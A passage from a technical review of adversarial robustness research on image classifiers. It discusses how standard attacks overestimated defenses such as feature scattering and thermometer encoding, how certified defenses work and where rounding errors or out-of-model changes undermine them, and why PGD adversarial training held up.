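On the contest network, accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than half a point. On the other four, the cross-entropy attack missed errors worth at least 20 points of accuracy. On the feature-scattering network, changing the loss alone did not find all of these errors. An untargeted attack using DLR left 48.96% accuracy, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered that by almost 12 points.

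Zhang and Wang had checked for signs of a misleading gradient by attacking their network with examples computed on other networks, including one also trained with feature scattering. The network kept about 80% accuracy or more, and they concluded that training had found a genuine solution. But transferred examples are often weak, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The test could have exposed a severe problem, but passing it was poor evidence that the network would withstand a better gradient attack.

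### One part of the gradient can drown out the other

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, looked for the reason that standard attacks performed so badly on these networks. An attacker wants the highest wrong score, $z_{\max}$, to exceed the correct score, $z_y$. The gradient of the difference has two parts:

$$\nabla_x(z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$$

If one part is much larger than the other, it determines the direction of the attack, even if the smaller part would have led to an error.

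Suppose the correct score starts at 5 and the best wrong score at 2, and the attacker can raise or lower one pixel's value by up to 8. Raising it reduces the correct score quickly at first, but that score levels off at 3 while the wrong score drops to 1. Lowering it barely changes the correct score, while the wrong score rises slowly at first and then climbs to 7, above the correct score. At the starting point, the correct score changes faster than the wrong score, so PGD raises the pixel's value and fails.

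Ma and colleagues' attack uses only one of the two scores for its first 20 steps, alternating between them across restarts, and the full difference for the remaining 80. It lowered accuracy to 45.07% on adversarial interpolation, compared with 73.05% for PGD, and to 42.16% on feature scattering, compared with 69.35% for PGD. On standard PGD adversarial training, the two attacks gave similar results, 44.70% for Ma and colleagues' attack and 45.32% for PGD.

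More computation didn't solve the problem for ordinary PGD. On 1,000 images, the model trained with adversarial interpolation still had 70.70% accuracy after 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Random restarts can help an attack avoid a small kink in the loss surface near the original image, but here the gradients were misleading across much of the allowed perturbation range.

According to Ma and colleagues, these networks also passed the five checks for obfuscated gradients. SPSA, the gradient-free attack they used, did slightly worse than PGD. But in Croce and Hein's audit, the gradient-free Square Attack did better than the cross-entropy attack on two of the four networks, lowering accuracy to 59.12% for feature scattering and 66.88% for adversarial interpolation. Those two networks did show a sign of obfuscated gradients, but only a sufficiently good gradient-free attack revealed it.

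### How much did label smoothing contribute?

Feature scattering, bilateral training and adversarial interpolation also used label smoothing. A smoothed label gives the correct class less than 100% probability and spreads the rest over the wrong classes. This encourages similar scores for all the wrong classes, so the gradient gives little information about which one is easiest to reach.

Ma and colleagues tested label smoothing separately. They trained networks of the same architecture with and without a smoothing setting of 0.5, the value Zhang and Wang used.

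| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD by almost six points, but barely changed its accuracy under the stronger attack. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concludes that smoothing gives no real or stable robustness. In its experiments, attacks with larger steps, more restarts or a starting point away from the original image often defeated smoothed networks. The paper disputes that imbalanced gradients fully explain this and leaves the cause open.

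An experiment in Zhang and Wang's own paper hints at the same problem. They replaced feature scattering with random noise and kept every other setting fixed. The network still scored 18.3% against 100 steps of PGD, although training on random noise normally gives almost no protection. They took feature scattering's much higher score, 68.6%, as evidence that the perturbations were the main source of robustness. But all these networks used smoothed labels, which can mislead the attacks used in the comparison.

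Label smoothing explains only part of these drops in score. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it inflated the PGD score by about 6 to 11 points, but the three methods that used it lost between 24 and 32. Sensible learning lost 23 points without it. Ma and colleagues suspect that stopping the training attack at a fixed probability also inflates the scores.

Stopping an attack early is not always this harmful. Max-margin adversarial training, by Ding and colleagues (2020), searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 47.18% to 41.44%, a larger drop than usual but a quarter of the drop for sensible learning. Max-margin training continues the attack until the network is wrong, while sensible learning may stop when the correct class still has 70% probability.

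MART, by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), is a different kind of exception, because a weak inner attack can't explain its drop in robust accuracy. It trains against ordinary multi-step PGD but changes the outer loss to give more weight to images the network already misclassifies. In *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the public code and results for the attack, the robust accuracy of a MART network trained with extra data fell from 65.04% to 56.29%.

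Weak testing probably explains much of it. Ma and colleagues tested a MART network trained without the extra data and measured 55.84% robust accuracy with PGD and 50.89% with their strongest attack ensemble. The five-point gap is larger than for standard adversarial training but much smaller than for the four methods above. The audited MART network still had 56.29% robust accuracy, far more than any of those four.

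### Added components can weaken the training attack

Designers often add a component to a network and train the whole system adversarially, expecting the two defenses to reinforce each other. But a component that makes gradients less useful also weakens the attack that generates the training examples. The next table gives results for four such combinations on CIFAR-10, at budgets of about 8/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of adversarial training alone.

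| Component | Reported | After a stronger attack | Without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

The comparison for k-winners-take-all is approximate. It uses the result that Tramèr and colleagues give for the same architecture, ResNet-18, in their discussion of ME-Net.

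Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues (2018), replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros that fills with ones as the value rises, like mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel either leaves the row unchanged or flips an entry, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed their own attack, LS-PGA, and ran seven steps of it inside each training step.

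LS-PGA was much too weak. On a network that used the encoding without adversarial training, it reduced accuracy only to 50%, whereas Athalye and colleagues reached 0% by using a smooth substitute for the encoding on the backward pass. The adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under LS-PGA but 30% under the stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak training attack, since the network had never learned to resist anything stronger. The original paper had already reported a sign of this weakness, as examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than LS-PGA did with full access to the model.

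The k-winners-take-all defense is designed to make the gradient useless. Xiao and colleagues (2020) kept only the largest outputs in each layer, here the top tenth, and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, which makes the loss jump. Between jumps the loss is almost constant, so its slope can't be used to predict the loss a little further away.

PGD found errors on this network almost by chance, even with 400 steps. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 of these steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 0.16%. PGD presumably had the same difficulty during training, so it failed to produce the examples needed to make the network robust.

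Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the jumps themselves also contribute to the low result by creating errors even where the network would otherwise be confident and correct. A better training attack might therefore not have brought the network back to 40%. Croce and Hein found a less extreme drop for another k-winners-take-all network, from 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack. A longer run of Square Attack then lowered the figure to 8.0% on 500 images.

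**ME-Net** discards random pixels and estimates their values from the rest. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained it against PGD, computing gradients as if the reconstruction step had changed nothing. They drew a new set of pixels to discard at every attack step but didn't average the gradient over several draws.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 40 draws of ME-Net's randomness, which lowered the defense's accuracy from 50% to 32%. They think it ended up less robust than plain adversarial training because the attack used to train it was too weak. AutoAttack, also with averaging, later reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net model to 26.3%.

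In this case the added component did provide a little robustness, apparently because the classifier had been trained on incomplete pictures. When Tramèr and colleagues took a version without adversarial training, removed the random preprocessing, and attacked the classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. But the full combination was worse than adversarial training alone, so the harm from weakening the training attack seems to have outweighed this benefit.

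Mixup inference ended up as robust as its base model because it left that robust network unchanged. Pang and colleagues (2020) blended each input with other images, mixing 60% of the input with 40% of another image, and averaged the network's scores over 15 blends. The base model had already undergone a form of adversarial training in which PGD attacked the network without the averaging step.

The original adaptive test computed several complete perturbations and averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step, using new blends each time, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The remaining advantage of 1.4 points over the base model may not be real, because they ran only 50 steps to limit computation and expected a longer attack to lower accuracy further.

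Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend, which alters images before classification, also gave no extra robustness when added to an adversarially trained classifier. The MeanSparse and neural ODE components on RobustBench left the original networks about as robust as before, or slightly less. A component added after training gives the attacker something new to get around, but it doesn't change the weights, which were trained against a strong attack. Putting the component inside the training loop can change the weights for the worse.

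### A strong attack on the wrong part of the system

Tramèr and colleagues found a related failure in a defense that had no obvious gradient problems. The defense, by Yin and colleagues (2020), trained a separate detector for each class. Each detector learned to give high scores to clean images from its own class and low scores to images from other classes, including adversarial versions of them. The classifier chose the class with the highest detector score and rejected the image if that score was too low.

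Training never included attacks on the detector for the correct class. The "dog" detector learned to reject a perturbed cat, but the "cat" detector didn't learn to keep recognizing that cat. An attacker could therefore lower the score for the correct class while raising the score for a wrong one.

The designers' own attack only tried to raise the wrong scores. When Tramèr and colleagues also lowered the right score and targeted each class in turn, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the system set to reject 5% of clean images. This was again lower than with ordinary adversarial training. They suggest attacking all the detectors during training. More PGD steps wouldn't fix the original method, because its inner maximization covered only part of what an attacker could do.

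### Separating weak training from weak testing

Designers often use similar attacks to train a defense and to test it, so a weak attack can both reduce real robustness and hide the damage. Two experiments show these effects separately. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under PGD ranged from 0% to 46% depending only on the training attack's starting point and step size, so the quality of that attack affected how robust the network was. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, smoothing the labels produced misleading gradients, which raised accuracy under PGD but left accuracy under a stronger attack almost unchanged.

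Na and colleagues (2018) trained their defense, cascade adversarial training, with a weak attack but tested it with a strong one. They generated multi-step examples on one network, then trained a second network on those and on new one-step examples. Their reported accuracy of about 16% at a budget of 0.015 held up in the 2018 study, but PGD adversarial training had over 70% at the same budget. The weaker training was associated with much lower robustness, but careful testing kept the reported accuracy from collapsing later.

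The four methods from the audit give less certain evidence about training because they differ from PGD adversarial training in their labels, losses and sometimes architectures, as well as in their inner attacks. They also had three to six points more clean accuracy than the contest network, and some of their lower robustness may come from that tradeoff. Ma and colleagues' label-smoothing experiment makes it unlikely that the labels caused the low final robustness, at least when the inner attack is strong, but no comparable evidence rules out the other differences.

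With thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and ME-Net, the added component may also make a robust solution harder to learn. Retraining each system against the attack that eventually broke it would help separate this effect from that of the weak training attack. If robustness rose to the level of plain adversarial training, the weak attack would have been the main problem, but if it stayed low, the component would also have contributed. This test would take a lot of computation for k-winners-take-all, because each attack step used 20,000 gradient calculations for a single image.

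## Why have certified defenses held, and where have they failed?

If the proof behind a certified defense is correct, no attack within the threat model can lower the certified accuracy, because the proof covers every change within the budget, including those no known attack would find. Attackers have still undermined certificates, either by exploiting rounding errors that the proofs ignore or by making changes larger than the proofs cover. The main drawback of certified defenses is that they misclassify many more CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images than adversarially trained networks do.

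### What a proof adds to a failed attack

Even a thorough attack can miss an error. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small MNIST network on an image of an eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts could not make the network misclassify it within a perturbation budget of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two.

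A proof, like the calculation for the first two-pixel classifier, shows the most that the correct class's lead can fall within the budget, so even a better attack can't make it fall further without exceeding the budget.

If a certified accuracy is correct, later research can therefore only raise it, by certifying images that a cruder method couldn't. On one MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues' fast method certified 91.79% of the test digits, and a slow exact solver raised this to 91.95%. Images that the solver couldn't settle still counted as errors.

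Certified training also fails more safely than adversarial training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while PGD training lowers only a lower bound. A loose upper bound reduces accuracy, but it can't leave errors undetected as a weak training attack can.

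### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range. Each pixel value starts with a range of plus or minus ε, and every layer then works out the lowest and highest value that each of its units could take. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, and inputs with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

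The half-widths use the absolute values of the weights because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more damage. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero, and it does the same to both ends of its range.

This example uses two pixels with values 120 and 100 and a budget of 8. This time the network has a layer of two ReLU units, one computing the sum of the pixels and the other their difference. The final score is the sum minus the difference minus 175, and a positive score means "cat".

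| Quantity | Original value | Half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 120 | 8 | 112 to 128 |
| Second pixel | 100 | 8 | 92 to 108 |
| Sum | 220 | 16 | 204 to 236 |
| Difference | 20 | 16 | 4 to 36 |
| Score | 25 | 32 | −7 to 57 |

The range for the score includes negative numbers, so IBP can't certify the image, even though it is safe. The sum minus the difference is twice the second pixel, which comes to at least 184, so the score can't fall below 9. IBP combined the lowest sum with the highest difference, but no single image can have both, because the lowest sum requires the first pixel to be dark and the highest difference requires it to be bright. This kind of slack tends to build up from layer to layer.

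Training can remove most of it. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues compute the cross-entropy loss on the worst case, using the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bounds of the wrong ones, and mix this with the ordinary loss. Gradient descent can then narrow the ranges by changing the weights. In the example, a network with one unit that computes twice the second pixel would give this image the same score, but with a range of 9 to 41, so IBP could certify it.

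The bounds are very loose early in training, so Gowal and colleagues found they had to start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

### Tighter bounds from convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter's 2018 method, convex relaxation, keeps track of how the units vary together. The difficulty is a ReLU unit whose input could be either negative or positive. If the input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output lies on or below the straight line

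$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

and on or above zero and $z$ itself. For inputs from −1 to 3, this replaces the bent ReLU curve with a triangle that contains it. With only straight lines left, the method can trace the final score back to the pixels. In the example above, both units stay positive, so they need no relaxation and the method finds the true minimum of 9.

Tighter bounds did not produce better networks at large budgets. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a faster version of convex relaxation. At a budget of 0.3, these networks reached 73.08% certified accuracy, compared with 91.95% for networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on relaxed bounds makes the weights too small. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the final bound. At most budgets, it relies less on the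 relaxation as training goes on.

A network also adapts to the proof method used in its training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP, then used three methods to bound its error rate under any attack with a budget of 0.3. IBP gave an upper bound of 10.68%. CROWN, a linear relaxation that usually gives tighter bounds, gave 65.26%, and convex relaxation gave 97.77%. All three bounds are valid, so the lowest one guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 89.32%.

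### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take any base classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of its input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to return under this noise.

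Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so $R$ is 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by 163 levels out of 255 and the answer would still be "cat".

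The proof compares the noisy copies of the original image with those of the attacked one. The two sets overlap heavily if the change is small compared with the noise, so the base classifier can't treat them very differently. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible base classifier, which has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. With two classes, the probability of the original answer falls to

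$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any other base classifier would do at least as well, so the theorem holds for networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

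Attackers broke several earlier randomized defenses by averaging over their randomness. Randomized smoothing already bases its prediction on such an average, and its robustness theorem holds whatever the attacker knows.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. They then set $p_B$ to one minus that limit, the highest it could be. If the network labeled 90,000 of those 100,000 copies "cat", the limit would be about 89.7%, and the certified radius would shrink from 0.64 to 0.63. With only 1,000 copies and the same share labeled "cat", the radius would be about 0.55.

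Random trials work here because they only have to estimate an ordinary probability, and the theorem covers the worst case. They would be a poor way to look for rare failures. Using them makes the guarantee statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance for each image that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. The number of samples also limits the radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies agree.

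Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics card. Predicting a class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The classifier gives no answer if the leading class isn't clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can leave two classes almost tied, so the classifier usually declines to answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it could disrupt a system that needs an answer every time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

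### Certificates and attacks on the same networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, on two MNIST networks trained for certification. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Unsettled images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Gowal and colleagues) | 98.34% | 92.83% | 91.95% | 88 |
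| CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% | 64 |

Gowal and colleagues measured 93.88% accuracy under PGD attacks, and AutoAttack later lowered that by 1.05 points. Their certificate, which predated AutoAttack, limited any such drop to 1.93 points. The adversarially trained networks in the same audit had no certified limit on how far their accuracy could fall.

The certificates also make gradient masking much less of a worry. On both networks, the gradient-free Square Attack did about one point better than the best gradient attack, which is a warning sign of masking. On an uncertified network, it would be unclear how many more errors a better attack might find. Here the certificates guarantee at most 88 more on one network and 64 on the other.

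On MNIST, these networks are also more robust than Mądry and colleagues' contest network. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 88.50%, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy and is below both certified figures. CROWN-IBP had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of all the MNIST networks in the audit. A later adversarially trained network reached 96.34%, according to the results published with Croce and Hein's code.

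### Why certified accuracy is lower on harder datasets

The next table compares certified networks with adversarially trained ones at the same budgets. The certified results come from Gowal et al., Zhang et al., and Cohen et al. The small ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and budget | Certified network, clean | Certified accuracy | Adversarially trained network, clean | Accuracy under attack |
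|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.32% | 99.26% | 96.34% (AutoAttack) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 71.52% | 53.97% | 84.46% | 57.99% (PGD) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 45.98% | 33.06% | 89.69% | 59.53% (AutoAttack) |
| Small ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 15.96% | 6.13% | 48.48% | 29.97% (PGD) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | 44% | 12% | 55.3% | 28.3% (AutoAttack) |

The certified figures date from 2018 and 2019, and the others from 2018 to 2020. Both kinds of defense have since improved. By April 2026, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had reached 73.71% at 8/255.

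Loose proofs explain little of the gap on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, PGD left the CROWN-IBP network with 34.58% accuracy, so even a perfect proof method could certify at most 1.52 points more. The network's low accuracy on unmodified images, fewer than half of which it classifies correctly, is a larger problem. Certified training has to keep the ranges narrow in every layer so that robustness can be proved, and this restricts what the network can learn. Adversarial training avoids this restriction because it doesn't have to make the network easy to analyze.

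The restriction is milder at small perturbation budgets. At 2/255, the certified network's certified accuracy was only four points below the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

Smoothing loses accuracy for a different reason. The base classifier has to recognize pictures through noise that is far larger than the attacker's change. For a radius of 3 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 1. A standard picture there has about 150,000 pixel values, so the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 388. Smaller radii need less noise and cost less accuracy:

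| ℓ2 radius on ImageNet | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

An ℓ2 certificate also provides an ℓ∞ guarantee if its radius is large enough to contain every allowed change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this conversion with state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results. However, the required radius grows with the number of pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, while even 4/255 on standard ImageNet images requires 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

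### Larger certified networks

According to the same 2026 paper, the best ℓ2 certificates come from smoothing and from limiting a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its score can change per unit of distance. In the original two-pixel classifier, with weights of 3 and −2, this constant is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}$, or about 3.6. The classifier's score of 35 therefore can't reach zero within an ℓ2 distance of 9.7 levels.

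Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit for a deep network, but often a very loose one. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the limit is 1,024, even if the ten together never stretch a distance nearly that much. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, as rotations do, so that the product stays at 1. Certifying an image then takes a single pass through the network, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these methods, points out, whereas smoothing needed about 100,000.

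Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million weights and gained little from growing larger. Keeping the layers distance-preserving during training took too much computation. *LipNeXt* updates the weights with less computation and replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighboring pixels, with simple shifts of the image. Its ImageNet networks have one to two billion weights and improve certified accuracy by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, so part of the accuracy gap may have come from certified networks being too small.

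### Rounding errors break an assumption of the proofs

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to a billion and then subtracting a billion gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to a billion. Subtracting the billion first and then adding 1 gives 1. Running a network involves millions of such operations, and their order depends on the software and hardware.

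Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to refute certificates from MIPVerify, an exact verifier that nevertheless computes with rounded numbers. They attacked adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in three steps:

1. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify would only just certify it, so that dimming it by another ten-millionth would have lost the certificate.
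2. They found the allowed change that brought the network closest to an error.
3. They made random adjustments of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding pushed the network into a wrong answer.

The attack produced an adversarial example within a perturbation size that MIPVerify had certified as safe. It needs a separate search for each way of running the network, because each rounds numbers differently. A certificate that holds on one machine may therefore fail on another.

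Fooling a verifier is easier for an attacker who built the network being verified. Jia and Rinard also designed weights that made CROWN give wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) likewise used specially built networks. A designer could, for example, include a constant so large that the verifier's calculation loses a smaller signal, which is still present when the network runs.

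Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, needed neither dimmed images nor special networks. They moved an image toward the nearest decision boundary until it was at the edge of its certified radius, then tried many nearby values that differed only in the last digits. Their success rates were:

- about 50% on random linear classifiers
- up to 23.24% on linear MNIST classifiers
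- 15.83% on an ordinary small MNIST network certified by an exact solver
- up to 21.11% on MNIST with randomized smoothing, which allows for a failure rate of only 0.1%

These rates overstate the practical danger. Jin and colleagues computed the length of each change with rounded arithmetic, so some changes may have been slightly longer than the radius. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length, the success rate fell to about 5% on random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% on the MNIST ones. They didn't apply this stricter test to neural networks.

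The attack also set each image's radius at the limit of what the verifier would accept. Published certified accuracy uses one fixed budget for all images, and most certified images probably have margins far larger than any rounding error. The 15.83% result therefore doesn't mean certified accuracy was 16 points too high.

Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius would not fix the problem for all networks, because the error depends on how large the numbers are and how many operations the network performs. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with extreme values whose radius was wrong by about 1,000.

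Their fix treats every intermediate result in the certificate calculation as a range wide enough to include the rounding error, and reports the lower end of the final radius. With this fix, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers model the exact arithmetic of the deployed network, or that designers avoid the problem by using networks with whole-number arithmetic. Research on this continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

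### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

Some attacks go outside the threat model without exploiting any flaw in the proof or the arithmetic. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large, smooth changes to an image's colors and brightness. The images still looked natural, but networks defended with randomized smoothing or CROWN-IBP misclassified them and certified the wrong answers.

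The original two-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. With pixels at 120 and 100, the score is 35, the label is "cat", and the certificate covers every change of less than 7 levels per pixel. An attacker who moves each pixel by 40 levels, to 80 and 140, lowers the score to −165 and changes the label to "dog". The certificate for the altered image covers every change of less than 33 levels per pixel, so it looks much stronger than the original certificate.

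Both certificates are correct, but each guarantees only that images near the one received get the same answer. Neither shows whether that answer is right or whether someone has already altered the image. Published certified accuracy isn't affected, because researchers calculate it from unmodified test images whose correct labels they know. In use, though, the system has only the image it receives, so an operator who treats a large certified radius as a sign that an input is genuine can be fooled.

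Preventing such attacks would require a proof that covers smooth changes in color and brightness as well as small changes to each pixel. More careful arithmetic can't prevent them.

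## Did adversarial training survive because it claimed little?

Adversarial training survived partly because it claimed little. The claim that held up covers one kind of change to an image, up to one size, and the networks do badly against attacks outside those limits. Within the limits, though, some of the robust accuracy figures that lasted were high, while other defenses with figures as low as adversarial training's lower ones lost nearly all their robust accuracy. Simple design, openness and selection after the fact also contributed, but they mostly explain why the reported figures were accurate, not why the networks were robust.

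### An accurate figure for a weak defense

Cascade adversarial training, which trains one network partly on adversarial examples from another, also held up in the 2018 study. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) also penalized the network being trained when its internal representations of an adversarial image and the clean image differed.

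They tested the CIFAR-10 version with attacks of very different strength:

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 16/255 | 69.1% |
| Five smaller gradient steps | 4/255 | 42.5% |
| Search for the smallest change that causes an error | 4/255 | 15 of 100 images |

Athalye and colleagues quote the last figure as 16% and couldn't lower it. PGD adversarial training had over 70% accuracy at almost the same budget.

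If Na and colleagues had stopped after the five-step attack and reported 42.5%, the same network's figure would have dropped about 27 points under a better attack, as much as the figures for feature scattering and the other methods that fell in the 2020 audit. The network survived because its designers had tested it well, so survival alone shows only that a reported figure was about right.

### Low claims that fell and high claims that held

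Reporting low accuracy under attack did not protect PixelDefend or adversarial logit pairing. PixelDefend's designers reported 46% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly what Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training. A better attack reduced PixelDefend to 9%, while the contest network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method still has 44%. Adversarial logit pairing had an even lower reported accuracy, 27.9% on ImageNet, and fell to 0.6%.

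High robust accuracy figures have also held up. Almost four years of public attacks lowered the MNIST contest network's robust accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 89.62%. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks now have over 70% robust accuracy, and no published attack has lowered their figures. The MNIST result is better evidence that adversarial training didn't survive just because it claimed little, since designers of the newer networks could run AutoAttack before publishing.

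Whether a figure looks modest also depends on the budget. The method that gave 47% at 0.031 gave over 70% at half that budget.

### Does simple design explain it?

Because adversarial training adds no component to the network, an attacker who runs PGD is already attacking the whole defense. Designers of more complicated defenses had more chances to test the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues found that such defenses often depended on only one or two of their components. They used simpler attacks than the original papers had, staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss.

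But simple defenses fell too. Adversarial logit pairing and feature scattering change only how a network is trained, and the reported robustness of both was badly inflated. An undefended network is just as simple and has almost no robustness. Simplicity helps mainly by making a wrong robustness figure easier to correct. Running ordinary PGD for more steps was enough to reveal the inflated figure for logit pairing, and AutoAttack did the same for feature scattering without being adapted to it.

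### Does openness explain it?

Athalye and colleagues ask designers for specific, testable claims. A complete claim states the accuracy, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, and ideally comes with code and a trained model. Mądry and colleagues provided all of this.

Many designers whose defenses failed also shared their code. Four of the nine defenses in the 2018 study had complete public code, and of those four, only adversarial training held up. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers had all published their code or supplied it on request.

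Openness probably makes a network easier to attack, but it also makes survival better evidence of robustness, because a defense that nobody else can run may last only because nobody has tested it. Attackers working without the original code can also make mistakes, as when the first attack on stochastic activation pruning targeted a weakened copy. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 contests avoided both problems by giving every attacker the same weights, budget and scoring rule.

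### Is the pattern circular?

"Adversarial training" can mean almost any training on adversarial examples, including feature scattering, logit pairing and adversarially trained thermometer encoding, all of which lost far more than a few points. If we exclude these failures because their training attacks were too weak, but define a "strong" attack only as one that produced a robust network, then the claim that adversarial training works with a strong attack is true by definition and predicts nothing.

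A definition avoids this if a reader can apply it to the description of a method before anyone attacks the network. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 recipe works well because it predates the contests and the audit:

- Multi-step PGD computes each training example against the current weights, maximizing cross-entropy for the correct label.
- Training minimizes that same loss, with unaltered labels.
- The network has no added defensive component.
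- The claim covers only the norm and budget used in training.

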